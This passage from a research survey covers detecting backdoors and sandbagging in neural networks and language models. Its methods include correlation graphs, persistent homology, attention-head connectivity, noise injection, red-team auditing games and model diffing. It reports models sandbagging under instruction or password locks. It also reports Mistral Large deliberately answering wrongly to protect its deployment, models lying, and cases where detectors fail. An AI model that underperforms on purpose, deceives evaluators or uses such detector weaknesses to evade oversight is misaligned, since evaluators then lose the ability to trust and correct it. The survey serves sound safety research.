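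Any of these methods would also have to do better than a simpler one. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) describes a graph method that did not. The method builds a small graph for each SAE feature from the tokens that occur together near the feature's strong activations, then clusters the features by the similarity of their graphs. The clusters had a purity of 0.760, where 1 means every cluster contains only one kind of feature. Clustering by plain token counts reached 0.854.

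## Collections of clean and backdoored networks

The most direct way to test whether backdoors change dependency graphs is to train many clean networks and many backdoored ones, build a graph for each, and compare the two groups. Unlike comparing two models, this shows how much graphs vary without a backdoor. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues applied this design to graphs of neuron activity, and several later studies build on their method.

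### Components and loops in a correlation graph

Zheng and colleagues run a set of inputs through a network and record every neuron's activation on each input. They compute the correlation ρ_ij between every pair of neurons, including pairs that no weight connects directly, and give the edge between them the weight

w_ij = 1 − ρ_ij

Neurons that always rise and fall together are therefore at distance 0, unrelated neurons are at distance 1, and neurons with exactly opposite activity are at distance 2. A drawback is that the graph places two neurons far apart when one reliably switches the other off, even though they depend strongly on each other.

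Persistent homology tracks how the shape of the graph changes as a threshold t rises from zero, which avoids having to choose one cut-off for the edges. An edge appears when t reaches its weight, and a filled triangle appears when all three of its edges are present. Together, the nodes, edges and triangles form a simplicial complex.

Two kinds of structure, components and loops, appear and disappear as t rises. Each neuron starts as a separate component, and whenever an edge joins two components, one of them dies. A loop is born when an edge closes a ring of neurons, and it dies when triangles have filled the ring. A structure's persistence is its death threshold minus its birth threshold.

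In a hypothetical network, four neurons, A, B, C and D, are in successive layers. The correlations are 0.7 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, 0.5 between C and D, 0.4 between A and D, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.1 between B and D.

| Threshold t | What appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Edge A–B | Four components become three |
| 0.4 | Edge B–C | Three components become two |
| 0.5 | Edge C–D | Two components become one |
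| 0.6 | Edge A–D | The loop A–B–C–D is born |
| 0.8 | Edge A–C, triangles ABC and ACD | The loop dies |
| 0.9 | Edge B–D and the other two triangles | No lasting change |

Three components die, at an average threshold of 0.4, and the loop has a persistence of 0.2. The loop depends on the direct link between A and D, the shallowest and deepest neurons. If their correlation were 0.1, the edge between them would not appear until the threshold reached 0.9. Triangles would then fill every ring as soon as it closed, so no loop would persist.

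A persistence diagram plots each component or loop as a dot, with its birth on one axis and its death on the other. Researchers can compare the diagrams of separately trained networks without matching their neurons. Zheng and colleagues reduce each network's diagrams to 12 numbers, including the average death threshold of the components and the greatest persistence of any loop.

The number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of nodes. In Zheng and colleagues' timing tests, 1,496 neurons produced up to 558 million nodes, edges and triangles. An SAE dictionary of 131,072 features would have about 375 trillion triangles, so the method could handle only a small sample of them.

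### Seventy clean networks and seventy backdoored ones

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on ordinary handwritten digits and another 70 on digits that included triggered images. They built each network's graph from a mixture of clean and triggered images.

Two of the summary numbers clearly separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones. In the backdoored networks, components died earlier, which means that neurons were more strongly correlated on average, and the most persistent loop lasted longer. This loop often contained a strong link between a shallow layer and a deep one, which was rare in the clean networks. Zheng and colleagues interpret these links as shortcuts from trigger to output.

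A closer check supports this explanation for only some of the networks. Zheng and colleagues counted how many layers the important edges crossed, using only triggered images. The edges that merged components crossed more layers in the backdoored networks (p < 0.001), as did the longest edges in the 500 most persistent loops (p = 0.017). But only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long short cuts, and they do not know what sets these networks apart.

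The difference between clean and backdoored networks may have more than one cause. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, which makes more neurons active and more of them correlated. A general rise in correlation would also be a structural signature, but it would not reveal a path from trigger to output.

### Detection with clean images only

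A defender usually has no triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues use altered copies of a few clean images instead. They make many copies, each with one pixel or small patch changed to a random value, and compute the correlations between neurons across them. Since each copy differs from its original in only one place, the correlations show which neurons respond together to small local changes. A trigger stamped on an image is also small and local, so some copies may partly activate the neurons that recognise it.

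The differences between the 70 clean and 70 backdoored networks remained significant with these altered images. This is evidence that a backdoor can leave a trace in the graph without its trigger, at least when the trigger is a small patch in an image. The method does not carry over easily to text, because replacing one word with a random one will seldom produce anything like the trigger.

To build a detector, Zheng and colleagues took the 12 numbers from each network already labelled clean or backdoored and trained a small neural network on them. They trained on 80% of the networks, tested on the rest, and repeated the experiment five times. Besides their own networks, they used some from TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote.

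| Networks | Trigger | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | λ shape | 0.89 |
| ResNet18, handwritten digits | λ shape | 0.97 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | λ shape | 0.97 |
| DenseNet121, small photographs | λ shape | 0.93 |
| TrojAI, ResNet50 | Random polygons | 0.87 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet121 | Random polygons | 0.69 |

The high scores come from an easier test, because all of Zheng and colleagues' own backdoored networks had a trigger of the same shape and the detector had already seen its effects during training. The TrojAI triggers varied, which may explain part of the drop in scores. The test sets were also small, with only 24 networks (20% of 120).

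The detector based on persistent homology classified 84% to 93% of Zheng and colleagues' own networks correctly, compared with 56% to 72% for a baseline that used a simpler summary of the same correlations. The baseline used the five largest singular values of the correlation matrix, which measure its strongest overall patterns, and the matrix's total size after applying each of three cut-offs. The baseline's best AUROC was 0.81.

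Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that inspecting the correlation matrix directly cannot capture the short cuts. The persistence diagrams contain only information that was already in the matrix. The baseline discards which layer each neuron belongs to, so a fairer comparison would include simple measures such as the average correlation between shallow and deep layers.

### What the two theorems prove

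Zheng and colleagues support the experiments with two theorems, which they describe as sanity checks.

Theorem 1 concerns artificial data with two relevant coordinates, one for the class and one for whether the trigger is present. Zheng and colleagues set the weights of two tiny networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of four on-off neurons. The clean network uses only the class coordinate, while the backdoored network uses both and reverses its output when the trigger is present.

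Half of the test inputs contain the trigger. On this test set, the clean network's neurons form two groups with identical activity within each group, and they form no lasting loop. In the backdoored network, each second-layer neuron responds to one combination of class and trigger, and has a correlation of about 0.58 with the two first-layer neurons that activate it. The eight neurons therefore form a ring, which closes at t ≈ 0.42 and fills at t ≈ 1.33.

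The theorem proves that a clean network and a backdoored one can have different loops, but not that every backdoored network differs from every clean one or that training tends to produce such a difference. In the same example, the signature vanishes if no input contains the trigger. The neurons that respond to the trigger then almost never change, and the four neurons that still vary form two identical pairs, so the backdoored network has no loop either.

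Theorem 2 is about sampling error. It says that the diagrams of N networks, each with at most m neurons, will all be close to their true versions if the number of inputs for each network is at least

16R⁶(log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

Here ε is the permitted error in the position of any dot, δ is the chance of exceeding it, R is an upper limit on the product of two activations, and r is a lower limit on a neuron's average squared activation. The bound grows slowly with the number of networks and neurons but quickly as r falls, becoming 10,000 times larger when r is ten times smaller. The guarantee is therefore weakest for networks with rarely active neurons, such as those that recognise a trigger.

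The "true" diagram in Theorem 2 is the one that unlimited inputs of the same kind would produce, so the guarantee doesn't help if those inputs never contain the trigger.

### Other attacks and other faults

In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) repeated the comparison with eight kinds of backdoor. They trained 70 ResNet-18 networks for each attack and 70 clean ones, all on small photographs, and averaged the persistence of the five longest-lasting loops in each network. The AUROC in the table is a rough estimate from the means and spreads, assuming both groups follow bell curves.

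| Attack | Trigger | Loop persistence | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.099 ± 0.025 | – |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.108 ± 0.036 | 0.58 |
| Blended | Faint pattern over the image | 0.119 ± 0.029 | 0.70 |
| PhysicalBA | Patch that works at different positions and sizes | 0.127 ± 0.029 | 0.77 |
| Refool | Reflection, as if in glass | 0.138 ± 0.038 | 0.80 |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.155 ± 0.026 | 0.94 |
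| IAD | Pattern generated for each image | 0.164 ± 0.034 | 0.94 |
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.176 ± 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Label-consistent | Small patch, added without changing labels | 0.195 ± 0.029 | 0.99 |

Every attack raised the average, so the effect is not limited to Zheng and colleagues' λ trigger. But the size of the increase varies greatly, and even an effective backdoor can produce a small one. WaNet's average is barely higher than that of clean training, though its backdoor works on 98.6% of triggered images.

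Long-lasting loops are not specific to backdoors either. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained classifiers without backdoors to recognise ten facial attributes, such as blonde hair, in photographs where the attributes are unevenly distributed between men and women. For all ten, normally trained networks had more persistent loops than networks trained to ignore gender. In the blonde-hair classifiers, the averages were 0.138 and 0.088. The two groups differ in training method as well as bias, so bias may not be the whole cause.

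Training on "unlearnable" images, which contain faint noise designed to prevent useful learning, also changed persistence. On ResNet-18, all six methods of making the noise gave higher persistence than in clean networks, but four of the six gave lower persistence on DenseNet-121. A detector that expects more persistent loops would therefore fail on some architectures.

Dolatabadi and colleagues see all of these cases as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of learning the intended task. If they are right, the method could help find several kinds of fault, but as a backdoor detector it would raise false alarms on networks that are biased but not backdoored.

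A backdoor need not raise correlations between neurons. In *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023) look for filters, the pattern detectors of an image network, whose activity on clean images correlates weakly with that of other filters in the same layer. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' account, because a filter that recognises the trigger responds to little in clean images, so it may vary independently of its neighbours there yet become strongly correlated with neurons near the output when the trigger appears.

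Hashemifar and colleagues used ten clean images and more than halved the attack success rate by removing suspicious filters. Correlation is one of four quantities in their score, so this is only weak evidence that low correlation identifies the right filters.

### Later detectors for image classifiers

Two studies extend the topological method. *Topological Anomalies for Trojaned Neural Networks detection* (La Commare, Ceccaroni and Brutti, 2025) replaces the summary numbers with persistence images, which convert a whole diagram into a grid of values, and adds a faster randomised version. *Topology-Driven Explainable GNNs for Trojan Detection in Deep Learning* (Ceccaroni and Brutti, 2025) feeds graphs of neuron activations to a graph neural network, which updates each node's description using its neighbours.

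*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) also uses a graph neural network, but it builds its graphs from a classifier's weights, so the detector needs no images. The nodes are the neurons on either side of the final layer, and the edges are the weights between them. Some versions add a graph of the first layer. The best versions correctly classified 98% to 99.9% of the researchers' own networks and 84% to 88% of networks from TrojAI.

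The graph's connections may contribute little to the TrojAI result. When the detector described each neuron by the mean, minimum and maximum of its weights, it classified 60% of the ResNet50 networks correctly, less than the roughly 63% it would have scored by labeling every network backdoored. Adding a histogram of each neuron's weights raised the accuracy to 88% without changing the graph's connections. A histogram describes one neuron at a time, so a classifier that ignored the graph might have done nearly as well.

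These accuracies are also somewhat optimistic because Vartak and colleagues tried 15 versions on each TrojAI collection and highlighted the one with the best test score. The ResNet50 test set had only 87 networks, so luck could account for a few percentage points.

*TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) looks for similarities between whole networks. It runs example images through many networks, records the final layer's activations, and uses tensor decomposition to express them all in terms of components that correspond across networks. It flags a network if its components correlate significantly with those of a network known to be backdoored. The better version of the method had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.93 across eight test collections.

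This suggests that backdoored networks process images in similar ways. But the correlations in TEN-GUARD are between networks, not between features or neurons inside one network, so they are not evidence that a backdoor changes internal dependencies.

### Language models and the need for labelled examples

Most language-model studies that use collections of clean and backdoored networks examine something other than dependency graphs. The closest to a graph is in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), which describes "attention focus drifting", where some attention heads in a backdoored model shift their focus to the trigger when it appears in the input. In one example, adding the trigger word "Entirely" to a review makes a backdoored classifier change its verdict from positive to negative. A detector based on attention drifting was developed with a collection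 of clean and backdoored models. Attention links words in the input rather than internal features, and the defender needs either the trigger or a good guess at it to see the shift.

Other researchers study LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that people share to customise a language model. An adapter adds ΔW = BA to a weight matrix, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be.

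In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter with 20 numbers, such as how strongly one direction dominates each weight change. For each of three model families, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then classified all 100 test adapters correctly.

That result has limited generality because the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", in training and testing. Each model family also needed its own classifier, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no signature common to all three families. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 6%.

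*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested how well such a signature transfers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model, a measure of how unevenly the change is spread across the weight matrices separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random seed affected the weights more than the amount of poisoned training data did.

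The detector's threshold also did not work at other ranks. With the threshold chosen for rank 16, the detector caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic still separated the groups at each rank, so a defender could choose a new threshold, but only with labelled adapters of that rank. On a small Llama model, the original statistic fell to 0.56 while several others reached 1.0. With only six adapters, however, some statistic could easily get a perfect score by luck.

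By contrast, Lelle's behavioural test, which adds phrases to prompts and checks whether the answers change, worked on the other models without new thresholds. On the original Qwen model, its AUROC was 1.0 when some phrases resembled the trigger and about 0.92 when none did.

These failures involve weights, not dependencies, but a detector trained on labelled graphs could fail in the same way. Such a detector learns whatever separates the clean and backdoored networks in its training set, which may be the effect of one trigger, one architecture or one training recipe. A convincing test would keep entire attacks and architectures out of the training set. The TrojAI test of DeBUGCN on mixed architectures does not do this, because both architectures appear in training and testing.

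A defender may also lack a suitable training set. Checking a large new language model this way would require many clean and backdoored models of the same kind and size, which only a few companies could afford to train. The examples would have to include the relevant kind of misbehaviour, because a detector trained on triggered backdoors may be no use for finding a hidden objective that has no trigger.

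The roughly 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen* and their matched clean controls would allow a proper test on smaller language models. No published study appears to have compared graphs of SAE features across such a collection.

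## One model observed while honest and while sandbagging

Separately trained networks differ in more than their backdoors, and their neurons do not match up one to one. A researcher can avoid both problems by recording the activations of a single model, with its weights fixed, once while it answers honestly and once while it sandbags. Each node then represents the same component in both graphs. The drawback is that the inputs must differ, because something in the prompt has to change the model's behaviour.

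### From head outputs to edges

Niyigaba and colleagues applied this design to attention heads. They gave a model 400 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and recorded every head's output at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. Each output is a list of numbers, so a single ordinary correlation cannot describe how two heads vary together. The researchers instead reduced each head's outputs to the K directions in which they vary most and compared the heads using canonical correlation analysis.

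For two heads, this analysis finds the weighted sum of the first head's numbers and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across the questions. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The resulting correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_K lie between 0 and 1, and the edge between heads i and j has the weight

S_ij = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ_r²)

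For Gaussian data this is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's output reveals about the other's. The formula favours one strong link over several moderate ones. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give a total weight of about 0.97, while two correlations of 0.7 give about 0.67, although both pairs sum to 1.4.

Because the analysis maximizes correlation, even pairs of unrelated heads get a positive weight with 400 questions. Niyigaba and colleagues keep only the top 25% of pairs and weight them equally. They took the 25% cutoff from brain-network studies, most of which keep between 15% and 35%.

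They then group the heads into communities, using the model's honest answers to a separate set of 400 questions, and keep these communities fixed. For each head, they divide the number of links to other heads in its community by the number of links it could have in the whole network. The within-community connectivity is the average of this fraction over all heads.

### Fewer links within communities

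Niyigaba and colleagues tested four models and found the communities with four algorithms. Within-community connectivity was lower under sandbagging in all 16 comparisons. As a control, they reworded the honest prompt and measured connectivity again. The table gives the range of changes across the four algorithms, in percentage points.

| Model | Told to sandbag | Honest prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|
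| Mistral-24B | −1.08 to −1.66 | −0.13 to −0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.31 to −0.70 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.69 to −1.27 | −0.03 to +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.50 to −0.55 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

These changes are larger than they look because each graph contains only 25% of the possible links. In one Mistral comparison, connectivity fell from 0.0702 to 0.0594, so the share of links inside communities fell from 28% to 24%. In the comparison with the smallest change, the share fell from 22% to 21%.

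Both graphs have the same number of links, so any drop in links within communities means an equal rise in links between them. The result therefore shows that the strongest dependencies moved, but not whether the heads became more or less dependent on one another overall.

The 16 comparisons are not independent, because the four algorithms divide up the same graphs. If each model's connectivity were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would fall one time in 16. The size of the changes is better evidence. In every model, the smallest change under sandbagging was at least roughly four times the largest change from rewording. The direction of the changes also stayed the same when the researchers replaced their edge weight with two other measures of similarity.

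### Switching off the heads that lost links

To test whether these heads affect sandbagging, Niyigaba and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads that had lost the most links in each community, at the last prompt token. They kept the instruction to sandbag in the prompt. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Zeroing the same number of random heads left accuracy at about 22% and 27%.

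The controls were three kinds of random selection, each repeated 20 times: heads from anywhere in the model, heads from the same layers as the graph-selected ones, and heads with similar numbers of links. Switching off the graph-selected heads recovered more accuracy than the average for each control, for all four models and all four algorithms. Under the honest prompt, switching them off lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

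Such controls are necessary because an intervention can work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to undo instructed sandbagging in Llama-3.3-70B by strengthening or weakening single SAE features. The best feature recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, but a seemingly irrelevant feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

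If the heads whose links change are simply the heads whose activity changes, they can be found without a graph. Niyigaba and colleagues checked this on nine models trained to sandbag, by selecting the same number of heads according to how much their activations changed. Switching off the graph-selected heads recovered more accuracy in all nine models, but the advantage was less than 8 percentage points in seven of them. It was 32 and 50 points in the other two. This is some of the most direct evidence that dependencies contain information that average activity misses. However, the experiment tested which heads to switch off in a known sandbagger, which is a different task from identifying one.

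### When the sandbagging is in the weights

Niyigaba and colleagues studied four of those nine models more closely, all versions of Mistral. Two are password-locked, and the other two are "circuit-broken", meaning further training has made their internal activations, as well as their answers, differ when the password is absent.

The researchers built their graphs without the password, because an evaluator who knew it would not need the method. They compared the locked model with the same model after a prefill, a short phrase inserted at the start of its answer that commits it to answering correctly. The prefill recovers part of the hidden ability, so the prefilled model serves as the honest version. The table shows the accuracy (%) that each method recovered.

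| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill alone | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Prefill, selected heads off | 57.6 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training the selected heads only | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Switching off the selected heads added almost nothing to the prefill's effect. Training a few adjustments to those heads worked much better than fine-tuning the whole model in three of the four cases, but it clearly beat the prefill in only one. The graph was therefore much less useful here than for instructed sandbagging.

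Niyigaba and colleagues report no connectivity figures for these models, so it is unknown whether links within communities also fall when the sandbagging is in the weights. This case matters most to evaluators because they can't detect it by reading the prompt.

### The shape of a cloud of activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applies persistent homology to language models. Each point is an input, represented by its last-token activations in one layer, and distance is the ordinary distance between two activation vectors. In Zheng and colleagues' graphs of image classifiers, by contrast, each point is a neuron and distance reflects correlation. Fay and colleagues' method therefore describes how the model spreads inputs out, not how its features depend on one another.

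Most of the experiments concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads, without altering the model itself. Fay and colleagues compared clean and injected inputs in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and found a pattern they call topological compression. The points for injected inputs lie further from their neighbours, so separate components merge later. They also form fewer loops, which are larger and last longer. "Compression" refers to this simpler structure, even though the points are more spread out.

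In the middle layer of Mistral 7B, for example, samples of injected inputs had about 155 fewer loops than clean samples. But in the final layer of the smallest model, injected inputs had more loops, and in the largest model the number of loops showed no consistent trend.

To measure the separation, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of clean inputs and 64 of injected ones, with 4,096 activation vectors in each sample. They reduced each sample to 41 summary numbers, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and trained a simple classifier on the rest. The classifier labelled every test sample correctly in every layer they examined, for all six models.

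This is much easier than judging a single input. Suppose a score differs between clean and injected inputs by only a tenth of its standard deviation. On single inputs its AUROC would be about 0.53, little better than guessing. The average of 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the two groups of averages would be 6.4 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC would be above 0.9999. A defender would also need to collect thousands of inputs that were all clean or all injected, though smaller batches can work. Batches of 100 inputs each were enough in the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B.

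The training and test samples also overlap. The dataset has about 62,000 inputs, but 64 samples of 4,096 inputs require more than 262,000 draws for each class. Each input must therefore appear in several samples on average, so the classifier is tested partly on inputs used to train it.

Fay and colleagues used linear classifiers as a baseline, which had the harder task of classifying one activation vector at a time. Linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate in the first layer of Mistral 7B and 100% accurate from layer 8 onwards. Logistic regression began at 87% and reached 100% by layer 16. The topological summaries may help describe how the two groups differ, but these results give no reason to prefer them as detectors.

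A second experiment by Fay and colleagues comes closer to measuring dependence. For a single input, they plotted each neuron as a point whose coordinates were its activations in two consecutive layers, then measured the loops among the points. On average, the loops differed between clean and injected inputs. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how values in one layer pair with values in the next.

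### Locked and unlocked models

Fay and colleagues also password-locked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and compared each model's activations with and without the password. The classifier again separated the two conditions almost perfectly, but the differences varied between the models. In Llama, loops formed later without the password in all five layers examined. In Mistral, this was true only of the two earliest layers, and by the final layer the effect had reversed and was far larger.

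The number of loops was more consistent: it was higher with the password in nine of the ten combinations of model and layer. Two examples are still too few for a detector to rely on this pattern in a new model. Fay and colleagues also list 3,347 questions for this experiment, fewer than the 4,096 activation vectors in a single sample, and do not explain the difference.

### What else differs between the prompts

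For these locked models, every prompt in one group contains the password and no prompt in the other does. Any method that can detect the password will therefore separate the groups, whether or not it detects suppressed ability. The groups separate clearly even in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, which suggests that the text itself accounts for some of the effect. A useful control would be to run the same prompts through the model from before the locking. If its activations separated equally well, the separation would not be evidence of sandbagging.

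Niyigaba and colleagues tested for this problem more thoroughly by trying five other prompts on Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B, in addition to rewording the honest prompt. These gave the model a persona, described the question as part of a practice quiz, asked it to compare the options carefully, told it to answer at random, or told it to refuse. Connectivity changed by −0.18 to +0.21 points, less than the smallest fall under sandbagging.

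These controls make it unlikely that a change of wording alone would produce the effect. However, none of them requires the model to work out the right answer and then give a different one. An instruction to "choose the option after the correct one" would require this without suggesting that the model deceive an evaluator. If that instruction also reduced connectivity, the signature would reflect this kind of task rather than sandbagging specifically.

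A model told to sandbag may not be using its knowledge at all. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag, chose answers mainly by their position in the list. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports the same pattern in small models and explains a test, borrowed from clinical psychology, that can distinguish it from deliberate avoidance. A person who does not know the answers scores at chance, so one who scores well below chance must know the right answers to avoid them.

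Niyigaba and colleagues' results are mixed by this standard. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, Mistral-24B scored 24% and Qwen3-32B scored 27% when told to sandbag, so either model could have been ignoring the questions. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5%, so it was probably avoiding correct answers. The control in which models were told to answer at random should help separate the two explanations, but the researchers do not report whether the models obeyed.

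### Who knows which condition is which

Both graph studies start with data labelled by condition. Niyigaba and colleagues also need honest answers from the model to define its communities. An auditor with an unfamiliar model has neither. A model that sandbags whenever it detects a test would also do so under the "honest" prompt, so the two graphs might be identical.

Without an honest graph, the auditor would have to judge connectivity by its absolute level, which varies between models. With communities from one of the four algorithms, Mistral-24B had a connectivity of 0.059 while sandbagging, higher than Llama-3.3-70B (0.058) and Qwen3-32B (0.052) had while honest. Treating the eight values from the four models as detector scores gives a very rough AUROC of 0.75, which indicates how much of the signal depends on having the honest condition.

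### Told to sandbag, or choosing to

Instructed sandbagging is easy to produce, but it may work differently internally from sandbagging that a model does without being told to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that simple, reflexive deception and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that works on one could miss the other.

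Studies of lying suggest the concern is justified. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested activation-based lie detectors on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived without instruction. The study covered lying rather than sandbagging, and its detectors did not use graphs, but detectors based on connectivity could easily show the same drop.

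Prompts also complicate comparisons of this kind. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that, in one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time when lying was merely useful and 88% of the time when told to lie. It also lied in a wider range of ways when told to. However, the prompt that told it to lie also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the difference does not come only from being told to lie.

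*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that what detects deception in a model's activations can differ from what controls it. The heads that restore accuracy when switched off may therefore be poor indicators of whether a model is sandbagging.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, used a better-matched pair of conditions. They asked Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems and let it find a developer's note among its files. In one condition, the note warned that the model would not be deployed if it performed too well; in the other, if it performed poorly. Nobody told the model to sandbag, but under the first note its accuracy was 67%, and in its reasoning it mentioned giving a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Neither graph study used a pair like this, which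 would address both the problem of differing prompts and the problem of instructed behaviour.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues developed a detector that needs neither a graph nor access to activations. They add increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights and measure its accuracy at about 100 noise levels. If the model is not sandbagging, noise should only lower its accuracy. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt the mechanism that suppresses the ability before it destroys the ability itself, so accuracy rises for a while.

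They repeat this with five different sets of random noise and compute

improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Taking the highest of so many attempts pushes the ratio slightly above 1 even in honest models, where it averaged between 1.00 and 1.14 on each benchmark. In models told to sandbag, it averaged between 1.18 and 10.3. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 without the password. Mistral Large with the developer's note had a ratio of 1.5, and two noisy versions of it solved all 30 test problems.

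A classifier using only this ratio was 96% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on. The ratio also avoids part of the prompt problem, because it compares a model with noisy copies of itself on the same prompt.

Noise can produce a high ratio without restoring the hidden ability. A ratio of 10.3 requires an initial accuracy below 10%. Noise that only made the model guess at random among four options would raise accuracy to 25%, giving a ratio of at least 2.5. Random guessing cannot explain the results on mathematics problems, where the model has to write out its own answer.

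The method does much worse on some trained sandbaggers. When Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to their two password-locked models, accuracy reached only about 16%, and on the circuit-broken models it stayed near zero.

### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues tested detectors under more realistic conditions. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team could use a small trusted model for comparison, but not the original versions of the five models.

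The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag by imitating the answers of a real, weaker model unless a password was present. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on computer-security challenges. One of the three harmless models was the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team studied the models' answers, tried different prompts, and used linear probes trained to detect deception. The team classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The probes had given Cedar high deception scores, but the team did not trust them. The probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and they failed on Oak.

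In the second phase, the blue team could train the models. They fine-tuned four of the five on a single correct solution to a task and looked for an unusually large improvement. This exposed Cedar, but they still got only two of the five models right. They ran out of time to test Oak on the security challenges. Later analysis showed that training on one example raised Oak's accuracy on those challenges by about 35 points. Harmless models improved too, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions, so the method also produces false alarms.

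After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection on the two sandbaggers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to be useful. In the same researchers' tests, models told to sandbag had typically reached a ratio of about 2. This is direct evidence that a sandbagging detector can work well on models told to sandbag and poorly on models trained to do so.

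They also looked at individual SAE features. Some suspicious features, such as one for admitting that information may be incorrect, were more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary conversation. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature during the same tests was one for refusing unethical requests. An auditor who saw that in a suspect model might well have concluded that it was sandbagging.

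Nobody tried a dependency graph in the contest. Niyigaba and colleagues later included Cedar among their nine trained sandbaggers. Switching off the heads they chose from their graph brought Cedar's accuracy to 81%, compared with 73% for heads chosen by activation change. But they already knew that Cedar was a sandbagger and did not report the same test on the three harmless models, so the false positive rate is unknown.

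## A model compared with its version before training

When one model answers two different prompts, some of the difference in its activations may come from the wording. A researcher who has an earlier version of the model can avoid this by giving both versions the same prompts, so that any difference in activations must come from the training between them. But training changes many things besides the hidden behaviour, and the researcher still has to work out which changes matter.

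### How model diffing works

Researchers call this comparison model diffing. It usually takes four steps:

1. Run the same inputs through both models and record the activations at the same layer and token.
2. Express the difference in terms of features. A researcher can encode both sets of activations with one SAE and subtract the feature strengths, subtract the activations first and train a new SAE on the differences (a Diff-SAE), or train a crosscoder on both models.
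3. Rank the features by how much they changed.
4. Read the inputs that activate the top features, or strengthen and suppress those features to see whether the behaviour changes.

The ranking treats each feature separately, so it does not measure dependence between features. Some researchers also score how crosscoder features interact, but that is a form of causal tracing.

When the inputs contain the trigger, however, a ranking can detect a change in dependence indirectly. In the earlier example of the coding model, the feature for unsafe database queries is no more active overall after the backdoor training, but among the 100 prompts that mention 2024, the number that activate it rises from 10 to 90. A researcher who knows the trigger can therefore find the link by averaging that one feature over those prompts. A dependency graph is more useful when nobody knows which prompts to select.

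The method used in the second step also affects the result. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. They may therefore miss a backdoor feature, which exists in only one model.

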